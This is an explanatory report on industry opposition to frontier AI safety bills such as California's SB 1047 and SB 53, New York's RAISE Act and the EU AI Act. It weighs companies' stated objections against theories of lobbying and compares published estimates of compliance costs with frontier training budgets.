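# What drove industry opposition to frontier AI safety bills

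## The bills, who opposed them and how each fight ended

Frontier AI safety bills are laws and proposed laws that require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, to guard against catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Most require developers to publish how they test for such dangers and to report serious incidents. Since 2023, legislators in the European Union, several US states and Congress have taken up such rules, and AI companies, investors and trade associations have fought many of them. Opponents have cited the cost of compliance, legal liability, vague duties, harm to models that anyone can download, competition with China, and the need for one federal rule instead of many state ones. Whether cheaper safety methods would have softened the opposition depends partly on whether these stated reasons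 actually drove it.

The best-known fight was over California's Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 that May. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, and told members the requirements were "not onerous". Wiener amended the bill again in August, the legislature passed it at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

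### Which developers the thresholds catch

SB 1047 placed duties on developers before training began, when nobody could yet test the model's capabilities. A law that applies this early needs a measure developers can work out in advance. Computing power is the obvious candidate because a company planning a training run knows roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations. That number remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

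Because chips get cheaper, a fixed compute threshold applies to smaller firms over time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) therefore covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a state agency could revise the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would change only with inflation. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

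Later laws replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares universities and young companies, however large their training runs. An earlier version of RAISE also covered distilled models (small models trained on the outputs of larger ones) that cost at least $5 million in compute. New York's legislators dropped that clause from the final text, which CSIS links to the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in January 2025.

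The EU set its thresholds lower. Its AI Act imposes documentation and copyright duties on general-purpose models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

These bills directly cover very few developers. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so these counts are better read as minimums, but nobody on either side claims that the bills directly cover many companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative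 Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, describing the targets of the federal bill he cosponsors as a "handful of companies".

### Seven laws and proposals

The table shows each measure's status in early December 2026. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing a model for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. SB 1047's term for this was "safety and security protocol".

| Measure | Date | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
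|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules, with the Code of Practice | Act 2024; Code July 2025 | For systemic-risk models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity. The voluntary Code spells out how to comply | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Safety framework, shutdown capability, yearly third-party audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations, with damages on top | Vetoed September 2024 |
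| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Law; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, yearly third-party audit | No confirmed figure | Law |
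| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Passed Senate July 2026 | Independent risk review at least every 120 days, yearly compliance review | Unsettled while in conference | Before a House–Senate conference committee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Published model information, risk plans, incident reports, independent verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | In committee, under revision |

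In CSIS's view, the most demanding proposals failed, while milder ones, close to what the leading companies already did, became law. The text of the bills supports this. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers renting enough capacity to train a covered model. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

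Third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law or its own framework, met more resistance. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed them. New York's included them in the first version of RAISE but removed them after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". In Europe, companies objected that the Code of Practice's provisions on outside evaluation went further than the AI Act. The drafters kept the provisions but let a provider skip the outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Illinois kept the yearly audit mandatory.

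Massachusetts has two proposals. Senate Bill 2630, the one CSIS compared, leaves outside audits optional. The one in the table is newer and much stricter. Senators passed it on July 23, 2026 inside a package of housing, research and defence spending, which the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) describes as including "guardrails against catastrophes". *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the newer proposal would have outside evaluators judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's own guidelines. The state would publish their findings but could not use them to halt development. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. The provisions went to a conference committee, which has until January 5, 2027 to produce a compromise,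 according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Governor Maura Healey, who left the provisions out of her own economic development bill, would then have to agree to it.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 and then split it into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would make the federal requirements a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not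 appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by December 1 and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November midterms.

### What the opponents of SB 1047 wrote

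Opponents argued against SB 1047 in letters to Wiener, legislative committees and finally the governor. Two of the most detailed letters came from coalitions of trade associations, and Ronak Daylami, a policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce, signed both on the groups' behalf.

In the first, dated May 8, 2024, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other groups opposed the bill as it then stood (SIIA 2024). They argued that frontier AI was a federal matter and that NIST, the federal standards body, should finish its own work first. They found the drafting unclear because the bill then covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and required a "reasonable margin for safety" without defining it. They wrote that this uncertainty would itself raise compliance costs. They objected that developers would be liable for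 uses of their models that they could neither foresee nor block. They also argued that duties to report incidents and shut models down could not work for open-source releases, because developers would have to monitor every downstream use. They expected that companies would probably move their training out of California.

The bill had changed substantially by September 6, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups asked Newsom for a veto. The National Venture Capital Association had joined the coalition by then. The coalition wrote that the amendments had touched only "issues at the edges" and that the bill remained broken at its core. It compared the bill to a rule that would hold an engine maker responsible for any dangerous car somebody later built around the engine. It also asked whether a developer could ever meet the legal standard of "reasonable care",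 meaning sensible precaution, if it could not rule out a catastrophe caused by a third party years later. The groups said they would instead support an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps one built on NIST's standards.

In September the signatories warned of investment leaving the state and of "other countries" that might come to dominate AI without following California's rules, but neither coalition named China.

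The letters from individual companies and investors focused on narrower points, at least in the parts made public. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes several of them. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would discourage the release of open models such as Llama, and the company has argued that developers would hold back for fear of being held responsible for what others did with their code. Google wrote that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI development. In a letter circulated by the incubator Y Combinator, more than 130 startup founders attacked the bill's "vague language" and claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed the claim about jail, saying the threat of prison came from a perjury clause for developers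 who lied to the state about their models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and founders out of California.

In the table below, the rows for the two coalitions are based on their full letters. The other rows include only the grounds for opposition that press reports quoted or summarised, so a company may have raised a ground even where its cell is empty.

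| Letter | Cost | Liability | Vague duties | Open weights | China or relocation | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade coalition, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (relocation) | Yes |
| Trade coalition, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (relocation, rival countries) | Yes |
| Meta | | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Google | | | | | Yes (California's standing) | |
| Y Combinator and founders | | Yes | Yes | | | |
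| OpenAI | | | | | Yes (relocation) | Yes |

Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also sent letters, and Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face sent a joint one. Anthropic did not ask for the bill's defeat, so it does not fit the table well. It offered support if Wiener made a list of changes, including scrapping the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications. The final text does not include the division.

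Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about SB 1047 but said little in them about the bill's protections for employees who report dangers at their own companies.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's veto message of September 29, 2024 took up only some of the opponents' arguments. His central objection was to the thresholds. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. The September coalition had made the same complaint three weeks earlier, writing that the bill equated size with risk and so was both too broad and too narrow. His second objection was that SB 1047 took no account of where a system was deployed or whether it handled critical decisions or sensitive data. Both coalition letters had similarly asked the state to regulate uses of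 AI rather than the technology itself. He also briefly raised a concern about curtailing innovation.

Newsom disagreed with the industry on the case for federal rules. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. The coalition had told him that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". He did not include liability for other people's misuse or the fate of open-weight models among his reasons, though the companies had pressed these complaints among their hardest.

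When Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, he also commissioned an expert report. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Three months later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. He had rejected the first bill for selecting models by size, but SB 53 does the same and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. An early version would have partly addressed this objection by requiring the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped the clause before the bill reached him.

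## Why a company may fight a rule that is cheap to follow

A company may fight a law that would cost it very little to obey because it objects to the law's other effects. A handful of employees might handle the testing and paperwork, but the same law may let a regulator hold back a product, make the company pay for harm its customers do, or make a stricter law easier to pass a few years later. The company may care far more about these effects but talk mostly about the paperwork, if it thinks legislators will find that complaint easier to accept. Opponents of SB 1047 raised six kinds of objection, and nobody can tell from their letters alone which ones mattered.

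### Stated grounds and drivers

A stated ground is a reason a company gives in public for opposing a bill. A driver is a reason whose removal would have ended the opposition or clearly weakened it. A stated ground can be true without being a driver. Suppose a company complains that a bill's duties are vague, but keeps fighting just as hard after legislators define every term. The duties may well have been vague, but the company had another reason to oppose the bill. A driver can also go unstated, since no company is likely to tell a governor that it dislikes a bill because the bill would help a competitor.

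Political scientists had the same difficulty working out whether American employers had wanted the welfare state. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) distinguished what a group wants from what it asks for after calculating what it can get, which they called its "induced" or "strategic" preferences. If the only two proposals that could pass are both close to what reformers want and far from what employers want, employers will back the milder one. A historian who reads only the record of that fight will find employers supporting reform.

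Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, showed how this happened with Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans passed in 1965. Until the autumn of 1964 the National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for industrial firms, opposed any such programme and told its members that the elderly did not need one. Democrats then won a landslide, and in late November the association warned a meeting of corporate leaders that it could count on only two members of the responsible House committee to oppose Medicare. By February 1965 one of its officials was writing to John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, that industry could strongly support five features of Byrnes's rival insurance plan.

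The political scientist Peter Swenson read that letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman read it alongside the association's internal records, which describe backing Byrnes as a way to win at least separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. At the time, the association was still urging its members not to surrender. All five points in the letter compared Byrnes's plan with the administration's rather than with having no programme at all. The association still had the same interests, but the odds of passage had changed.

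*Misrepresented Interests*, a later study of the Medicare fight, argues that historians have been too confident in inferring what businesses really thought from the official positions of national business organisations. Broockman does have some evidence of members' views, though, because a poll the association took in January 1965 found them almost unanimously against Medicare in any form. The objection still applies to the California coalitions, which wrote letters on behalf of many companies that may have disagreed with one another or hardly cared.

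Broockman lists four common reasons for misstating a preference. People may back a tolerable proposal to head off a worse one, as the manufacturers did, or offer support in exchange for a seat at the negotiations. They may accept a policy now because of how it will shape politics later. They may also exaggerate their opposition to a bill they could live with, hoping for concessions. Exaggeration is the biggest problem in interpreting opposition to the AI bills, because it makes mild discomfort look like outright rejection. Broockman borrows Swenson's comparison to a car buyer, who has no reason to look enthusiastic if he thinks the salesman might still cut the price.

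Companies also pick arguments that suit the listener. Hacker and Pierson distinguish lobbying and donations from what they call structural power, which comes from officials' fear that investment will go elsewhere. This fear can influence policy even when no one lobbies. It is stronger in state governments than in national ones because businesses can move between states more easily than between countries. In the early twentieth century, state commissions consistently cited economic harm as their reason for postponing social reforms. A company therefore has reason to warn California legislators that it may relocate, whether or not it plans to. OpenAI and both trade coalitions gave such warnings about SB 1047.

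### Adding up the burden

A rough sum makes the different grounds comparable. Call the expected burden of a law on one company B:

B = C + D + pL + U − G

C is the direct compliance cost of staff, testing, audits and paperwork beyond what the company would do anyway. D is the expected cost of delay, which is the chance that the law holds up a release multiplied by what the company would lose if it did. Expected liability, pL, is the probability p that the company is held responsible for a harm multiplied by the amount L it would then pay. If existing law already exposes the company to such a judgment, only the increase in expected liability counts. U is the expected cost of stricter rules that this law makes more likely. G is the value of gains such as barriers to rivals, legal certainty and a better reputation. If G is larger than the sum of the other terms, B is negative and the company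 should want the law to pass.

Every number in the following example is invented.

| Term | Assumption | Expected cost | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Staff, testing and paperwork | $1.5 million | 2% |
| D | 10% chance of a delay costing $192 million | $19.2 million | 24% |
| pL | 0.1% chance of a $10 billion judgment | $10 million | 12% |
| U | 5% added chance of later rules costing $1 billion | $50 million | 62% |
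| G | No gains | $0 | 0% |
| B | | $80.7 million | 100% |

A lobbying campaign that would cut the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points is worth up to a fifth of B to this company, or about $16 million. That is more than ten times the cost of obeying the law.

If compliance were free, B would fall only to $79.2 million, and the campaign would still be worth almost $16 million. Safety techniques could lower B more by reducing its other terms. If faster testing halved the chance of a delay, B would fall by $9.6 million, more than six times what free compliance would save.

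The example also shows why the definition of a driver has to include reasons whose removal would only weaken the opposition. Without U, the largest term, the remaining $30.7 million would still justify spending about $6 million on lobbying. Removing any one term would therefore not end this company's opposition, though removing U would clearly reduce it.

Different assumptions would reverse the ranking. With U at zero, the chance of delay at 0.5% and the chance of the judgment at 0.001%, B is about $2.6 million, and compliance makes up more than half of it. The formula therefore shows only which quantities someone would need to know before deciding whether compliance cost is important.

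It also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to losing $10 million for certain. A company might pay much more than $10 million to avoid that risk if such a judgment would bankrupt it. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, which limits L.

### The theories behind the terms

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a burden on a few companies produces so much lobbying. Everyone on the winning side of a political fight benefits, including those who did nothing. In a small group, each member's share can still be large enough to justify the effort, but in a large group it rarely is. Suppose a safety law would bring 40 million people benefits worth $400 million in total, or $10 each. A campaign that raised the bill's chances of passing by 20 percentage points would be worth $2 to each of them, while the company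 in the example has $16 million at stake. Advocacy groups such as the sponsors of SB 1047 partly make up for this, but they have to raise money from people who could leave the giving to others.

Olson's argument also applies inside an industry. A company that pays for a campaign protects its competitors too, so each company has some reason to let others pay, and those with the most at stake tend to pay more than their share.

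Delay can cost money even if no regulator blocks anything. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to build a factory, an investment it cannot undo. The factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the firm does better by waiting even though building now would be profitable.

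As with a factory, a developer cannot recover the money it spends on a training run. If nobody knows what a new law will require before release, a developer may sensibly wait for clearer rules, losing revenue in the meantime. Clear rules that arrive early could shorten the wait.

The same reasoning gives companies an argument for postponing the law itself, since Hacker and Pierson note that American institutions make legislation hard to reverse once it passes. In May 2024, the trade coalition asked that NIST finish its work first, which fits this pattern. But catastrophes are also hard to reverse, so a legislature that waits for better information also takes a risk.

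In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. His main example is gun registration leading to confiscation. Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege. It would also give the government a list of gun owners' addresses, which would make confiscation cheaper and so more attractive to some voters. This can happen even when there is a sensible line between the two policies, because other people may not stop at it.

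Some features of frontier AI laws could lead to stricter rules later. Incident reports and published safety frameworks would give a state the information it needs to run a stricter scheme. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency change its compute threshold later. A developer that found the bill's first-year duties tolerable could reasonably have worried about the later ones. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where a policy that most people consider beneficial fails because some of them fear what will follow.

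Fear of the next law is also the easiest part of B to exaggerate, since nobody can check a prediction about a future legislature. Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely when voters are fully rational and have plenty of time, and each voter has one favourite policy and likes others less the further they are from it. A rule that is unpopular today would then stay unpopular after the first law passed. He also notes that refusing the first step can provoke a backlash that brings about what its opponents feared. U therefore has to be based on the chance of harsh rules if the bill passes minus the chance if it fails. If defeat makes harsh rules more likely, U is negative and the company would do better to support the modest bill.

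This strategy had mixed results in the history of Medicare. In 1960 the American Medical Association and business groups backed a small programme of state aid for the elderly poor, hoping it would satisfy the demand for a larger one, but Medicare passed five years later. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that wrote the final Medicare bill, roughly tripled the programme's scope. Broockman thinks Mills probably did so partly to prevent universal health insurance, which the United States still does not have.

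A company may also fear that if it complies easily, lawmakers will impose stricter requirements. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman 1980) models an enterprise whose planners use its current performance to set its future targets. The enterprise has to weigh the higher reward for better results now against the harder targets they bring later. In Soviet planning, the standard example, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which weakened the manager's incentive to try (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). Likewise, if a developer shows that a safety test is quick and cheap, the next bill may require that test and others.

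Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and almost disappeared with it. Developers have a weaker form of this protection, because a state that keeps raising its demands may worry that they will move to another state.

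A rule can also bring a company gains (G), which give it a reason to support the rule. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep new competitors out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this is profitable. In their model, a dominant firm competes with small firms, and a measure such as a mandatory product standard raises everyone's costs. The small firms cut their output and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If a standard raises the price by $2 a unit and costs the dominant firm 50 cents a unit, the firm earns an extra $1.50 on each unit it was already selling. The gain disappears if customers would stop buying rather than pay more.

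This theory gives a reason to be suspicious of large AI companies that ask for regulation. It explains less about SB 53 and RAISE, which raise costs for the dominant firms and do not apply to most small ones. A large developer could still gain an advantage over a rival of similar size that has not yet written a safety framework.

Employers have lobbied for legal certainty before. In the early twentieth century, injured workers sued their employers, who found the lawsuits expensive and hard to predict. Hacker and Pierson cite a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers in which 95% of employers favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents. Laws providing it spread quickly from that year. The association, which later fought Medicare, wanted these laws because they replaced an unpredictable liability with a predictable cost. AI developers could support a safety law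 for the same reason if following it protected them in court, but they would be more likely to oppose one that added new lawsuits to the existing ones.

### Four tests of a stated ground

Broockman addresses the problem of preferences by watching how an organisation's position changes with its circumstances, over time and between audiences. Two of the tests below apply this idea to AI bills, and the other two look at who opposes a bill and what they spend to stop it.

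If an objection is driving a company's opposition, the opposition should ease when legislators remove its cause from the bill. But a company hoping for further concessions has good reason to call every amendment inadequate. The coalition that dismissed the changes to SB 1047 as marginal in September 2024 may have been sincere or bargaining, and its letter doesn't show which. Opposition can also ease for reasons unrelated to the bill's text. The manufacturers softened towards health insurance for the elderly because they expected to lose. If a company changes its mind just as a bill becomes certain to pass, the amendment deserves less credit.

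A company that accepts a duty in the EU but calls the same duty unworkable in California probably does not believe it is unworkable. Broockman made a similar comparison with Mills, who spoke readily about Medicare to audiences he treated as elderly constituents but avoided the subject with chambers of commerce.

A company can have innocent reasons for opposing one rule and accepting a similar one, though. A developer that has already built a testing programme for one government can offer it to a second at little extra cost, so it may sincerely oppose the first law and accept the next. A promise to test for dangerous capabilities also carries more legal risk in a statute that lets a prosecutor sue when the tests miss something than in a voluntary code. And a company may accept a law in one place because it has no hope of stopping it there.

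Compliance cost under a bill cannot explain opposition from a startup far below its thresholds or an investor who trains no models, because neither would pay anything to comply. Both may still have something to lose. If the bill led Meta to stop releasing its Llama models, startups that build products on Llama would suffer, even though the law placed no duty on them. Investors own shares in companies that are covered or hope to grow large enough to be. A covered company that stays silent may also oppose the bill through its trade association.

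Letters cost companies little, so spending is better evidence of how much they care about a bill. If a company pays $5 million for a campaign that it expects to cut a bill's chances by 20 points, it must value the bill's defeat at $25 million or more. But outsiders seldom know what effect the company expected, and the same lobbyists usually work on many bills, which makes it hard to tell how much was spent on each. Low spending is weak evidence that a company doesn't care, because it may be relying on others to pay or on the state's fear of losing investment.

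Even an exact figure for political spending would not show whether companies opposed a bill because of liability, delay or fear of the next law. Some political spending has little to do with any particular bill. Political action committees, through which American companies donate to candidates, give much more to whichever party controls Congress. Broockman takes this as a sign that they are buying access, since their preferences are unlikely to change every time the majority does.

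## What compliance would have cost against frontier training budgets

Direct compliance cost, the C in the burden formula, is the easiest term to check because most of it is people's working time. Trade groups that opposed SB 1047 complained about this cost but did not estimate it. In August 2024 NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, joined the Chamber of Progress and six other groups in warning Newsom of "burdensome compliance costs". The only cost they discussed in any detail was the $100 million threshold. They argued that nobody could work out the average cloud price it relied on, because large customers negotiate their own prices. That objection concerns which models the bill would cover, and it matters only to a developer spending close to $100 million.

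The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI will add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the economy, but it does not estimate how much the bill would reduce that gain. It says the duties are "perhaps impossible to comply with" for developers of open-source models. If that is true, hiring more compliance staff would not help them.

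Two published estimates deal specifically with frontier developers, one from a group that wanted stricter rules in Europe and the other from a critic of New York's RAISE Act.

### The estimate for Europe's draft rules

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is the more detailed study. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, released it in December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Act, and used it to argue for binding duties on general-purpose models. The study estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under discussion. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to identify and reduce its risks with the help of independent experts, test it throughout development, document it and set up a quality management system.

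The Future Society counted only the work that Article 28b would add to what developers already did. For internal evaluations of a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed five extra full-time staff for three months, at a total cost of about €362,500. Three were operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two were researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in Anthropic's advertisements for this kind of work. It assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen the work by a third, so the same team would need five and a third months for a model at 10^26 and cost €644,042.

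The Future Society assumed that external evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat €30,000, and that one and a half of the developer's own staff would assist them. A one-month evaluation would then cost about €92,000. For the largest models, it assumed a stricter three-month evaluation, costing about €216,000, and a 90% chance that the model would fail and need a second one. Multiplying by 1.9 gives an expected cost of €410,201. For documentation and quality management, it used a flat €360,000 for a model of any size, taken from the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

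| Training compute (operations) | Total investment | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | All compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61m | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234m | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | €0.98m | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457m | €0.51m | €0.16m | €0.36m | €1.03m | 0.22% |
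| 10^26 | €1,993m | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

At 10^26 operations the three items add up to €1,414,243, which is 0.07% of €1.99 billion. (The printed shares appear to count compliance as part of the investment, which is why the top row has 1.34% where simple division gives 1.36%.)

The share falls because the compliance cost grows much more slowly than the investment. Between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the compliance cost rises by about 70%, while the investment rises 33-fold. Chips and other hardware make up about a third of the investment in the smallest model and 97% in the largest, and a developer needs roughly ten times as many chips for ten times as much compute. The number of lawyers and the length of the compliance document don't grow in proportion to compute.

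### What belongs in a training budget

The 0.07% figure also depends on a high estimate of the training budget. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips used to train each model, as if they would be worthless afterwards. It argued that cloud providers often lacked large enough clusters, so developers had to buy their own chips, and that raising this capital was the real obstacle to building a model. But a developer can reuse the chips to train its next model or serve customers.

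Compliance is a much larger share of the training cost when the price of the chips is spread over their working life. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at $41 million, citing Epoch AI's database. The Future Society's figure for GPT-4's compliance cost, about $1.1 million at the exchange rate it used, is 2.7% of that, or twelve times the share it published.

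The same effect holds for the largest models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at around $100 million, less than a twentieth of The Future Society's total investment. Compliance would cost about $1.5 million, or 1.5% of the training cost. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less to train, so if the European estimate carried over to California, 1.5% would be close to the maximum for a model at its compute threshold.

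Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a third method, which counts all the computing and other technical costs that lead up to the finished system, including abandoned training branches and any "teacher" model whose outputs helped train the final one. It excludes staff and hardware purchases. Developers could also exclude work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that extra safety testing could not push a model over a legal threshold. The three worry that a developer could make a model look cheap by counting only its last training run. They say the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of another model that helped to train it. Their method would give a larger budget than counting the final run alone, so compliance would be a smaller share of it.

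Training budgets have grown since these estimates. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will each cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The paper puts each training programme for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion a model for late 2027. Those last figures are rough because they appear to come from a consultancy rather than developers' accounts. If the compliance cost stayed at $1.5 million, it would be 0.05% to 0.15% of the projected 2027 training cost.

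In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that frontier models trained that year would cost on the order of $1 billion, above the consultancy's range for 2026. Either costs rose more slowly than he expected or his figure covered more than a training programme. Compliance would have cost less than 3% of even the smallest of these budgets, GPT-4's $41 million.

### The estimate for New York's RAISE Act

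The second estimate comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute opinion piece that argues advocates of AI safety laws play down the cost of compliance. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The version they read still required third-party audits, so complying with the final law should take less time.

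He did not convert the hours into money. The table does so using three hourly wages from a longer article he had published that March, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The first two are official rates for a compliance officer and a lawyer, and the third is a market rate for a contract software engineer.

| Hourly wage | First year | Each later year | Highest first-year cost as a share of $100 million |
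|---|---|---|---|
| $42.67 (compliance officer) | $46,000 to $120,000 | $12,000 to $68,000 | 0.12% |
| $100.61 (lawyer) | $108,000 to $283,000 | $28,000 to $161,000 | 0.28% |
| $395 (contract engineer) | $423,000 to $1.11 million | $111,000 to $632,000 | 1.1% |

The official wages exclude benefits and office costs, and frontier developers pay well above them, so the bottom row is probably the safest to use. Even in that row, the most pessimistic answer is about 1% of a $100 million training run. The draft's penalties would have started at 5% of compute costs and risen to 15% for later violations, or $5 million to $15 million on a run of that size. A developer would therefore have saved very little by ignoring the law.

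Oddly, the critic's estimate is lower than the advocates'. The Future Society estimated that a five-person team would spend about 4,600 hours on internal evaluations of one model at 10^26 operations. The critic's figure, which came from language models, was 2,810 hours or fewer for everything RAISE required of a company in its first year. The two laws had different requirements, and The Future Society counted hours per model rather than per year. Still, the gap makes it hard to dismiss The Future Society's figure as an advocate's deliberate underestimate.

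Rinehart's method, telling chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a rule would take, is much weaker. In March he had tried it on a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed under Biden's executive order. The rule would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

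The highest answer is four times the lowest, and nobody has complied with the rule, so there is no record to check them against. Rinehart called the estimates "heroic" and described them as a gut check. In his June piece, he took the chatbots' disagreement as a sign that RAISE's costs were hard to predict. The answers could equally have differed because a language model can produce a plausible number of hours without any evidence of how long the work takes.

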